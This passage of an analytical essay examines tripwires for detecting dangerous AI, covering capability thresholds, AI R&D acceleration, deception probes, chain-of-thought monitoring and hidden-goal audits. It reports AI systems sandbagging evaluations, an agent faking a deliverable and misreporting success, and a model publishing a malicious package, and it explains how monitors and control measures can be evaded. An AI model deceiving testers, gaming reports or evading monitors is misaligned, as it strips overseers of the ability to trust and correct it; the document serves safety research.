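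Cheaper tests can rule out danger, since a model that can't answer questions about weapons won't be able to guide an amateur through making one. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it may answer the questions and still fail in the laboratory. Companies relied on cheap tests while models were weak, but as models pass more of them, companies can learn much about the danger only from expensive tests.

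### The biology threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a model with CB-1 abilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could substitute for the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be above the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, below the higher one.

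Anthropic responded to the model reaching CB-1 with safeguards rather than a pause, which is the kind of response Karnofsky describes. It sells the model in two versions. The one for general use, Fable, has filters that block most biology research tasks. Vetted organizations can get Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of one of its tests. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage group and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths group said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

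Other results from the same test point away from CB-2. No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overrate how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. Saving an expert three weeks is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model can replace the expert's judgment about what will work.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell which result would have changed it. In the model above, the reading rose by 79 percent, but there is no published value of D to compare it with. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he doubts that this way of testing would catch such a step change in advance.

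Ability at this kind of work will probably rise in sudden jumps. Suppose that making something takes 20 steps and all of them have to succeed. If a model's advice gets each step right 80 percent of the time, the whole attempt works about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it works about 36 percent of the time. A test of the complete task would show almost nothing for years and then a jump, while tests of the separate steps would show steady improvement. Feasibility scores that stay low are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a model is far from a dangerous ability, and a project gets more warning if it also tracks the steps.

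### A rate trigger in practice

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for speed, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI abilities improve. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research had a similar clause, alongside one for the level of ability. It would trigger if models could do all the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or if anything led to a dramatic acceleration compared with 2022–2024.

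METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's own estimate, which Mowshowitz quotes from the material on Mythos 5.2, was 1.88 (interval 1.62 to 2.28). When Anthropic refitted its calculation 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

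The documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, did not classify that model as having met the tripwire's threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the documentation is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is going.

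Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the line, because it could not rule that out from its own numbers. A trigger that fires when the best estimate reaches 2 would not have fired at 1.88, but one that requires the company to rule out 2 would have. The stricter rule seems right for a tripwire, because a missed acceleration is much harder to undo than an unnecessary pause. It would also produce more false alarms, which a company that has to make money will want to avoid.

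Bostrom's test is whether improvement is unexpectedly fast, and the acceleration of AI R&D surprised some of the people who follow it most closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A rate trigger based on those forecasts would have fired well before anyone argued about a factor of two.

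A rate trigger also needs the right measure. Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model as without AI, while the pace of overall progress had not quite doubled. People can misjudge their own productivity, and faster work on one part of a project doesn't speed up parts that have to wait for computers. A tripwire set on the employees' answers would have fired long before one set on benchmark scores.

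The METR figure also gives a rough idea of how far AI research is from Bostrom's fast takeoff. Bostrom expects the explosive phase to begin once the system does most of the work of improving itself. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate, then even if AI were responsible for all of the extra 0.9, it would account for 0.9/1.9, or about 47 percent, of the total. This estimate is crude because AI was already helping before October 2025, but it suggests that AI research is uncomfortably close to that point.

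Measurements of the rate of progress come late. Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for example, was published on November 5, 2026, and covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, 16 weeks earlier. It agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about once during the 16-week delay. A threshold set at a quarter of the danger level gives two doublings of warning, so the delay would use up about half of it.

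Outsiders have an even harder time. Including more of Anthropic's unreleased internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. Redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair concern, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the estimate.

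Anthropic continued its research when it met the threshold. Under its current policy, which replaced firmer commitments, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and gives its leaders a veto over big advances. On November 30 it announced something closer to Bostrom's option of slowing the system down. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company must wait 14 days before using new frontier models to help improve future ones. It also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

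### Tests that underestimate the AI

All of this assumes that the tests measure the AI's full ability. If ability doubles every four months and the tripwire is set at a quarter of the danger level, it should give eight months of warning. But if the tests detect only half of the AI's ability, the tripwire fires one doubling late, which leaves four months. If they detect only a quarter, it fires when the AI reaches the danger level, which leaves no warning.

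Testers can also cause such errors themselves. In 2024, Google's security researchers Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand described *Project Naptime*, in which they reran a published test of how well language models find flaws in software. They gave the models room to reason, tools such as a debugger, and several attempts at each problem. The top score on one group of tasks involving a common type of memory error rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Anyone relying on the first result would have greatly underestimated the models.

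Better-funded tests have the same problem in a milder form. The teams in the biology test of Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational issues, some of which may have come from the software around the model. A test can also be too easy to measure further progress. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip writes that by May 2026 the best model could handle tasks of about 12 hours, close to the longest that METR's collection could measure. Once models solve everything in a test, their scores stop rising, and a rate trigger would register that as a slowdown.

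An AI might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues showed in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that models would do this when they had a reason to. They gave models a set of multiplication problems and a goal of advancing mathematical research. The models then came across a document saying that their developers would remove their knowledge of arithmetic if they scored above 50 percent. That threshold was an ability tripwire with a level trigger, and the models knew the level.

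Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent of the problems right when the document gave it a reason to do well, and 34 percent, which was below the threshold, when a high score meant losing its abilities. OpenAI's o1 dropped from 82 percent to 62, which would still have set off the tripwire. Three other models showed no such drop. The experiment gave the models both the motive and the threshold, so it doesn't measure how often they would underperform deliberately on their own. If a tripwire were kept secret, a model would have no reason to aim for a score just below it, but companies publish their safety frameworks, and later models may well learn about the thresholds from their training data.

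In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues tested whether people could catch an AI deliberately underperforming. One team trained five models, some of which did this under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Examining the models' answers failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Examining their internal processing was more promising but still led to wrong conclusions.

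Training the models a little further on the task before retesting them worked best. A single correct demonstration was enough to bring out the full performance of the sandbagging models. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. That ambiguity is acceptable for an ability tripwire, which requires an accurate score but not an immediate explanation for the earlier low one. The method requires someone to know what a correct answer looks like, which gets harder as the tasks approach the limits of human ability.

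Researchers had trained these models to sandbag, and a model that had learned to do it by itself might resist further training better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging" as a route to catastrophic harm, and its list of limitations includes the chance that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest models voice suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. A model would have to suspect a test, at least silently, before it could sandbag selectively.

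Sandbagging is an ability that limits where a project can put the threshold. If an AI learns to fake a low score convincingly before it reaches T, the tripwire will never fire, however often the project tests. The threshold must therefore be below the level at which the AI can deceive its testers, even if that is far below the level at which it could do any other harm.

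## Content tripwires: watching what the system represents inside

An AI that fails a test on purpose can give the same answers as one that is too weak to pass. A content tripwire monitors what the AI represents internally, where the two differ. Bostrom's main example is a monitor that would trigger an automatic shutdown and a review after any change in how the AI represents its final values.

This tripwire could fire earlier than the other kinds. It might stop an AI on the day its values changed, before the AI acted on the new ones.

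To build a tripwire that detects harmful changes to a system's final values, programmers would have to find where the system represents those values and be able to read them. They would also need a trustworthy record of what those values should be, and a way to tell harmful changes from the ones that come with ordinary learning.

In the easiest version Bostrom describes, the monitor only looks for unexpected patterns in the AI's use of resources or in its algorithms. A sudden jump in memory use would count, and noticing it doesn't require understanding the AI's concepts. In the hardest version, the monitor continuously compares the AI's beliefs, plans, subgoals and justifications with what the programmers expect.

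Bostrom hopes this version could catch what he calls the "conception of deception", the moment when an unfriendly AI first forms the intention to hide its true intentions. Until then the AI had no reason to hide anything, so the first such thought should be visible. But the AI might erase the trace a moment later, so he wants the tripwire to run all the time, alongside a "flight recorder" that keeps a complete trace of the AI's activity on a medium that can't be overwritten.

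### The Tripwire program

In 1992, Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire, a security program that watched for unwanted changes inside a computer system. Bostrom's use of the same word may well be a coincidence. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) explains the need for the program with a story about Ellen, who looks after 50 networked computers. One morning she finds that somebody logged in at 3 a.m. with full administrator rights and deleted the logs before leaving. The intruder may have altered a few system files to make it easy to get back in, but Ellen has tens of thousands of files and no idea which ones to check.

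To use Tripwire, an administrator first lists the files to monitor. For each file, the program computes a fingerprint, a short code that will almost certainly change if the file does, and stores it in a baseline database. At each later check, it computes the fingerprints again and reports any added, deleted or altered files. The administrator can tell it to ignore certain changes, so that it allows a log file to get longer but still reports a change of owner. After a legitimate change, the administrator updates the baseline.

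An intruder with full rights could also alter the baseline, so Kim and Spafford recommend keeping it on something like a read-only floppy disk. Bostrom's flight recorder uses a write-once medium, which protects the record in much the same way.

By early 1994 Kim and Spafford had reports of at least seven cases in which the program had alerted administrators to intruders. The program doesn't need to interpret the files. It can easily find them by name, and a fingerprint is enough to show that a file has changed.

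The administrator has to set the baseline and judge the changes. If Ellen installs Tripwire after the break-in, the intruder's altered files go into the baseline, and later checks will report them as unchanged. If she doesn't exclude the files that change every day, she will get long reports that she soon stops reading. Kim and Spafford thought that even 300 lines per machine per day would defeat the purpose.

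### Written goals and learned values

Bostrom's tripwire could work in nearly the same way for an AI with an explicit goal in its code. The goal that Dr. T. R. Eason rewrites at night is a line of text in a known place, so a fingerprint would reveal the change at the next check. The programmers have a baseline because they wrote the original line, and any change is suspicious because they have no reason to expect one.

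A tripwire that looks for changes in an AI's values would miss an AI whose goal was badly chosen from the beginning. Bostrom describes an AI that wants to make its sponsor happy. Its final goal is the same when it is being helpful as when it thinks of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, so the tripwire would never fire. To catch this AI in time, the tripwire would have to monitor its plans.

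Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which have no line of code like that. They consist of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the network gives good answers. If such a network has final values, they are spread over weights that also store its knowledge of grammar and geography. Bostrom anticipated this difficulty, pointing out that some neural networks are opaque because they represent information holistically and in ways that need not match human concepts. He thought this might be a reason to avoid them.

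A company can still take a fingerprint of all the weights together, which shows whether anyone has edited or swapped a finished model. But this can't monitor the model's values. An alarm triggered by changes in the fingerprint would go off constantly during training, because every step changes the weights. After training the weights normally stay fixed, so the alarm would stay silent whatever the model did. Claude Mythos 5 would have had the same fingerprint before and after it published its malicious package.

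The network's activations, the numbers it computes from its weights and the text it is working on, do change during a run. They differ for every word, so comparing fingerprints is useless, and somebody has to interpret them.

The baseline is also harder to get for a trained network than for a goal that programmers write, because programmers know what the goal says from the start. A network has no values to record before training, and by the time it has something like values, nobody has checked whether they are the right ones. A first snapshot taken then could record the wrong values as the baseline, just as Tripwire installed after a break-in could record altered files as the originals.

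### Concepts that change as the system learns

The meaning of a written goal also depends on the AI's concepts, so it can change even when the wording doesn't. Suppose an AI has the goal of filling a vault with gold, which its programmers have defined as a yellow metal about 19.3 times as dense as water. Gold-plated tungsten fits that description almost exactly. If the AI learns to make it, it can fill the vault with tungsten without changing the wording of its goal or triggering the tripwire.

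Suppose the AI instead learns atomic theory and rewrites the definition as "atoms with 79 protons." It now pursues what the programmers wanted more accurately than before, but the change triggers a shutdown.

Bostrom mentions the harmless case in an endnote to an earlier chapter. When an agent's ontology (its basic concepts for describing the world) changes, the agent might change how it represents its goal to carry the old goal over into the new terms. His tripwire fires at "any change", including this one.

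The 2012 paper on oracle AI describes a related tripwire that shuts the system down when its basic concepts of the world change. In the gold example, it would fire when the AI adopted atomic theory, even if the AI had not yet changed its goal. The programmers could then decide for themselves what "gold" should mean. That seems better than waiting for the goal to change, because it stops the AI when the meaning of the goal first becomes uncertain. The tripwire would still miss the tungsten, since an AI can learn to plate metal without any new basic concepts.

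This tripwire is hard to use because a system that learns a lot will change its concepts a lot. People would want an advanced AI to make scientific discoveries, and some of the best ones would set off the tripwire. The programmers could limit the tripwire to big changes in basic concepts, but they would have to decide which concepts are basic. The concepts that matter most for safety may be everyday ones like "person" and "harm", which could change without any scientific revolution.

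Small changes can also add up. Suppose a concept loses 1 percent of its remaining original content each week, and the tripwire fires at a change of 5 percent. If the monitor compares each week with the one before, the tripwire never fires, although only 0.99^52, or about 59 percent, of the original is left after a year. If the monitor compares each week with the original, the tripwire fires in the sixth week, but it would also fire then for a concept that had improved at that rate. Kim and Spafford's program can likewise let a large change through if an administrator approves a long series of small updates without checking their combined effect.

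### Probes

Researchers can now read some of what a neural network represents with probes, which are small classifiers trained on its activations. To make a probe for lies, they collect examples of the network lying and telling the truth. For each example, they record the activations at some point in the network as a list of numbers, h. They fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest answers. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a high score means that h extends far in that direction.

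Probes add little computation because the network computes its activations anyway. In 2014, a participant in the reading group for *Superintelligence 13* imagined something similar. The AI would learn a list of taboos one by one, and a monitor would halt the relevant part of its thinking whenever a taboo's representation became active above some threshold. The teachers would know where each taboo was represented because they had put it there, whereas researchers using probes have to find the right direction in the activations.

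A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on a small Llama model using the role-playing scenarios from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). They then tested it on three other sets of scenarios. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about insider trading, but only 0.606 on sandbagging, not much better than guessing.

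When they trained probes on the test scenarios, the scores were at least 0.869 on all three. So the activations did contain the information, but the role-playing probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over, apparently because it relied partly on surface features of the role-plays. Researchers can detect deception fairly well once they have the right direction, but to find it they may need examples of the kind of deception they want to catch. That is a serious limitation for a tripwire, whose main purpose is to catch something that hasn't happened yet.

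Yoo and Skapars found a partial remedy. They split the activations into 100 main directions of variation and had a language model describe each one and judge whether it would carry over to other settings. A probe limited to the 19 most promising directions closed 78 percent of the gap to the best achievable result on one of the insider trading sets, but only 25 percent on sandbagging.

A model may encode deception in many directions rather than one. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) removed each direction that encoded deception from the activations, then looked for another. They found about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Their probes did no better than chance on the smallest models but were more than 90 percent accurate on some of the larger ones. It is encouraging that deception was easier to detect in the more capable models,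 though the largest had only 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which compares 2,000 probes, also casts doubt on a universal deception detector. On one set of questions, matching the probe to the type of deception raised the score from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. The paper recommends that organizations decide which threats they care about and build a probe for each. This would work for familiar kinds of deception, but a superintelligence might well invent a new one.

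### Detecting a hidden goal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to get one probe to cover many settings by using much more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes that combine activations from several layers and many words of text. To avoid arguments about what counts as deception, they limited themselves to knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false.

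One of their experiments comes close to a monitor on final values. They used two models that already had different hidden goals from other training. Both denied having a certain goal, in transcripts with the same structure, but only one was telling the truth. No behavior tripwire could tell the two denials apart. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, and at one threshold it caught 94 percent of the lies while flagging 3 percent of the honest denials. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in the same setting.

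The probe shows only whether a denial is a lie, so testers have to ask about the right goal first. They could go through a list of candidates, and the probes were very good at telling a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. But the list would include only goals the testers had thought of, just as Ellen has to tell Tripwire which files to monitor.

The experiment also had a baseline that a real project would lack. The researchers knew which goal each model had because the goal was a product of deliberate training. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

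- The text in front of the model clearly shows it, for example in the output of a tool.
- The model says it once the researchers remove whatever was pressuring it to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without believing it.

None of these helps much with a goal that a model has picked up by accident and is hiding. The text the model is given doesn't have to mention the goal, and its developers don't know what training has taught it. Removing the pressure works only if the model has no other reason to lie, and in Bostrom's treacherous turn the AI always has a reason to lie until it is strong enough not to need to.

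A probe for falsehoods also doesn't cover misleading omissions. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks with some added difficulty and compared their reports with what they had done. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said so. Another made its own text file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than the honest agent. A probe might catch the second agent's false report. But if that agent had forwarded nothing and left the label out of its report, it might not have said anything false.

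Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions for a secret side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, filled in "yes" or "no" as the answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two. On a set of scenarios called SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. The best language model that monitored only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and cost far more to run.

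The margin is small, and the monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning, which might have helped them. The agents had also been told to carry out the side task, so the experiment does not show how well the probe would detect a plan an agent came up with itself. Still, the results suggest that reading activations can compete with watching behavior, even in long, multi-step tasks.

### From a score to an alarm

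A probe with a high AUROC may still not be a usable tripwire if lies are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 denials is a lie, and that a probe catches 94 percent of lies and flags 3 percent of honest denials. Out of 100,000 denials, it would flag 94 of the 100 lies and 2,997 honest denials, so only about 3 percent of its alarms would be correct.

The problem gets worse when the probe checks every step of a long task. If it wrongly flags 3 percent of honest steps, and its errors are independent, an honest agent has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.97^100) of at least one false alarm in 100 steps. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the probe would have to wrongly flag only about 1 honest step in 2,000.

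A probe also has to read the right model. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in their agents' transcripts, but they replayed the transcripts through a second model and read its activations instead of those of the models that had deceived. This is convenient when a company does not give outsiders access to its model, but it detects signs of deception in the text as the second model processes it, not the first model's intentions.

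With a false alarm rate of 3 percent, a probe is better suited to selecting cases for closer inspection than to shutting a system down. In the example with 100,000 denials, a slower and more careful monitor would have to check 3,091 of them, including 94 of the 100 lies. Probes are already cheap and reliable enough for some commercial uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a team at Google with adding them to production versions of its Gemini models. But a company that can run a probe on all its traffic still may not be able to read a model's final values, and nobody has yet shown that probes can identify a goal that people don't already know about.

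Probes also differ slightly from the tripwire Bostrom described, because they detect the state a model is in when it lies rather than its first thought of deception. They can run at every word, as he wanted. But he imagined an AI that had never thought of deceiving anyone until one particular moment. A language model has learned about lying from an enormous amount of human writing, long before it could have any plans to hide, so there may be no first thought of deception for a tripwire to catch.

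### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. It includes plans, subgoals and justifications, so at first sight it is almost exactly what Bostrom asked for. It is also in ordinary language, although he expected neural networks to be opaque.

Written reasoning is easy to find and usually easy to read. It can expose a plan that nobody thought to look for, which a probe trained on known examples may miss. It can also show the purpose of a plan, which helps a monitor distinguish a harmful change of plan from a harmless one. If an agent writes that it will delete a log to hide its mistake, the monitor has a record of the reason for the deletion. Companies already use this kind of evidence. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, OpenAI monitors both actions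 and written reasoning.

But the model produces its written reasoning, just as it produces its answers, and that reasoning may not match the processing that leads to its actions. In Kim and Spafford's terms, it is more like a report the computer writes about its own files than a fingerprint of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues call monitoring based on written reasoning fragile, citing *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. They note that models are getting better at tasks without written reasoning, and that developers have repeatedly put pressure on the written reasoning by accident during training, which can teach a model to leave things out.

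The Mythos 5 incident shows how a monitor can go wrong even when it can read the model's reasoning. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which would have misled the reasoning monitors that Anthropic tried afterwards, because they had no independent record of what the model believed. A probe for statements the model knows are false might help by showing whether it believed what it wrote. The probe might also give no clear answer, because a model with biased reasoning may not be lying in any simple sense.

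In the experiment with hidden goals, the probe still detected the lies after the researchers removed the written reasoning from the transcripts, so activations can contain evidence that is missing from the text. A chain of thought can also describe an unusual plan that nobody has trained a probe to detect. A project building a content tripwire today would therefore benefit from monitoring both activations and written reasoning, but it would still lack a trustworthy baseline for the model's values.

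It may also not be able to rely on written reasoning for long. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that new designs could quickly make models much harder to monitor. In some, a model would do more of its thinking by feeding internal states back into itself without putting them into words. In others, agents would send each other such states instead of written messages. Redwood Research wants companies to publish evidence of how each architecture and training method affects monitoring, so that people can weigh the loss against any gain in performance. Companies have yet to decide how much of their models' reasoning will stay in words, so they could still follow Bostrom's suggestion of avoiding opaque architectures.

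## How much transparency each type needs

Each type of tripwire needs a different kind of transparency. Behavior tripwires depend on seeing a system's actions, ability tripwires on measuring its abilities, and content tripwires on reading its internal states. If a model stopped putting its reasoning into words, only its internal states would become harder to read. People could still record which files it opened and test how well it wrote software.

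### Actions, abilities and internal states

A behavior tripwire needs only sensors around the AI to detect its actions. An ability tripwire also needs the AI's cooperation to measure its abilities, because an idle AI reveals nothing about what it could do. A content tripwire needs access to the AI's internal states and a way to interpret them.

An auditor's access to a model depends partly on permission. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that outside auditors of unreleased models generally get only the inputs and outputs. The AI Security Institute found that the promising methods for detecting sandbagging require deeper access than outside evaluators often get. An auditor who has only the inputs and outputs can test a model's abilities but can't run a content tripwire on its activations, no matter how much the science improves.

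| Tripwire | What people must observe | Earliest warning | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Actions on every channel that matters | The first forbidden attempt | An unwatched channel, an attempt that succeeds at once, or harm through permitted actions |
| Ability | Performance on tests of dangerous skills | The approach of a dangerous skill level, with or without a plan | Deliberate underperformance, an untested skill, or a jump between tests |
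| Content | Internal states and what they mean | The first plan or change of values | States that people can't read or misread, values that were wrong from the start, or danger without a plan |

### A plan on Monday and an escape on Friday

Suppose a boxed AI plans an escape on Monday, gains the hacking skill it needs on Wednesday and tries to escape on Friday. A content tripwire could stop the AI on Monday, an ability tripwire on Wednesday and a behavior tripwire on Friday.

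The Friday alarm requires only a detector at the exit. The Wednesday alarm requires a hacking test on the right day and an AI that does its best on it. The Monday alarm requires somebody to recognize a plan in the AI's internal states before the plan has had any effect outside. In this story, earlier warning requires more transparency because the danger starts inside the AI and only later becomes visible from outside.

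Early evidence is also weaker. An AI helping a novelist write a prison break also represents an escape plan, and an AI that forms a real plan on Monday may abandon it by Tuesday. Four extra days of warning are very useful, but they come with more false alarms.

The Monday alarm might have very little time to work. Like Bostrom, Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, wants to catch an AI's first thought of deception before the AI can hide it. He compares a monitor for such thoughts to the neutron detectors in a nuclear reactor, which trigger the emergency rods as soon as the reaction starts to grow. But he thinks the thought could be readable for as little as a millisecond. A monitor that took one instantaneous reading per second would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it. Turchin therefore wants AI designs that keep such thoughts readable for as long as possible.

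A plan that takes until Friday gives the monitor more chances to spot it, because the AI has to store the plan somewhere and return to it. Cywiński and colleagues assume that a model must represent secret knowledge internally to act on it. If a monitor had a 30 percent chance of spotting the plan on any given day, and the chances were independent, it would have an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7^5) of spotting the plan within five days. The chances would probably not be independent, since an AI that had learned to disguise the plan on Tuesday could do the same on Thursday.

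The alarms could fire in a different order than they do in the story. An ability tripwire set well below the danger level could fire months before that Wednesday, long before the AI had a plan. The AI could also gain the skill before it forms the plan. Bostrom's AI that wants to make its sponsor happy thinks of the electrodes only after it has become intelligent enough. In both cases the ability tripwire gives the earliest warning, and nobody has to read the AI's internal states.

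Even the behavior tripwire could fire before Friday. The AI might scan the network on Tuesday to find out which skill it needs, or try a honeypot that looks easy enough for its present abilities. But in general, an AI needs both a plan and the skill before it can carry out a deliberate escape, so a detector that responds only to the escape itself will fire last.

### Dangerous systems without a plan

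An AI can be dangerous without ever intending to deceive anyone. Turchin gives the example of an AI that is asked to remove all spherical objects from a room and cuts off the head of a person in it. A content tripwire for deception would not go off, and neither would one for changes in final values, because the AI still has the goal that people gave it. A monitor that compared the AI's plans with what its makers expected might catch the problem, if the AI worked out an explicit plan before it acted.

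The Claude models that broke into real organizations during hacking tests are a less extreme case. They had not planned an escape, so a simple network detector would have given an earlier warning than any monitor that looked for a plan.

A system can even mislead its testers without a plan. For their sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues trained models to underperform unless a password appeared in the prompt. They suspect this training created a reflex, and that the models may have had no real concept of themselves as underperforming. After the game, they trained probes on examples of deliberate sandbagging and tried them on two of the models, Cedar and Oak. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and its probe scores were higher without the password than with it. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and its scores were the same with or without the password.

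Oak's activations may still have differed in a way these probes did not detect. But the result makes it risky to assume that every deception comes with a readable intention to deceive. Taylor and colleagues mention that future models could sandbag without thinking of it as sandbagging, which they call "deep deceptiveness", after a 2023 essay by Soares. For such a model, a test that brings out its full ability would be more useful than a search for an intention to deceive.

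### The search for a planted goal

A 2025 Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could find a goal that a model was hiding. One group of researchers planted the goal, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the goal was.

The planted goal was to get high ratings from reward models, which are programs that rate an AI's answers during training in place of humans. The researchers invented about 50 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher ratings to answers that mention a country's population in parentheses. They trained the AI on documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them, and finally trained it not to admit what it was doing.

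*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. People can therefore find a planted goal without knowing what they are looking for, and no one has shown that probes can do the same. But four teams are too few to measure how much each form of access contributes, because auditors also differ in skill and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

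Researchers can repeat the game with AI auditors as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the same model, search its training data and use tools for interpreting its internal states. The agent found the goal in 13 percent of runs and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Searching the training data and interpreting the internal states were both key to success. Training data doesn't fit neatly into any of the three meanings of transparency, since it is a record of how the system came about. It can suggest hypotheses that nobody would think of from chatting with the model.

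Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Their version also exploited five biases that they had left out of the second stage of training, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. It almost never confessed, even to an automated questioner that had been given the secret. Two tricks that had sometimes worked on the original model, including having it write the user's next message, also failed.

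Researchers found a feature, a recurring pattern in the model's activations, that became active when the model inserted population figures, recommended films for no reason or exploited other biases. It also became active on the training documents that described the biases. The feature seems useful as a sensor for a content tripwire, although it also responded to chemistry and to text about machine learning. The researchers were unsure whether finding it would have led an auditor to the model's goal.

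Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used the replicated model to compare levels of access more directly. They trained a removable add-on that stays off while the model answers, then switches on and reviews the answer with access to the model's internal states. None of the add-on's training examples contained the invented biases. The add-on caught 96.6 percent of the answers that exploited a bias and wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that read only the answers caught 46.1 percent and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent. The model with the hidden goal caught none when asked to review itself without the add-on.

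Internal access roughly doubled the detection rate here, because the biases were fictional and an outside reader could not have known them. But in the best version, switching on the add-on slightly changes the states it is supposed to read. That version was right 96 percent of the time, compared with about 85 to 87 percent for versions that left the states untouched.

Other experiments found less benefit from looking inside. *AuditBench* contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58 percent without looking at internal states. Tools that did read internal states helped somewhat on the easiest models but made the investigator slightly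 worse on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. Some tools produced so much noise that they distracted the investigator from questions that would have worked.

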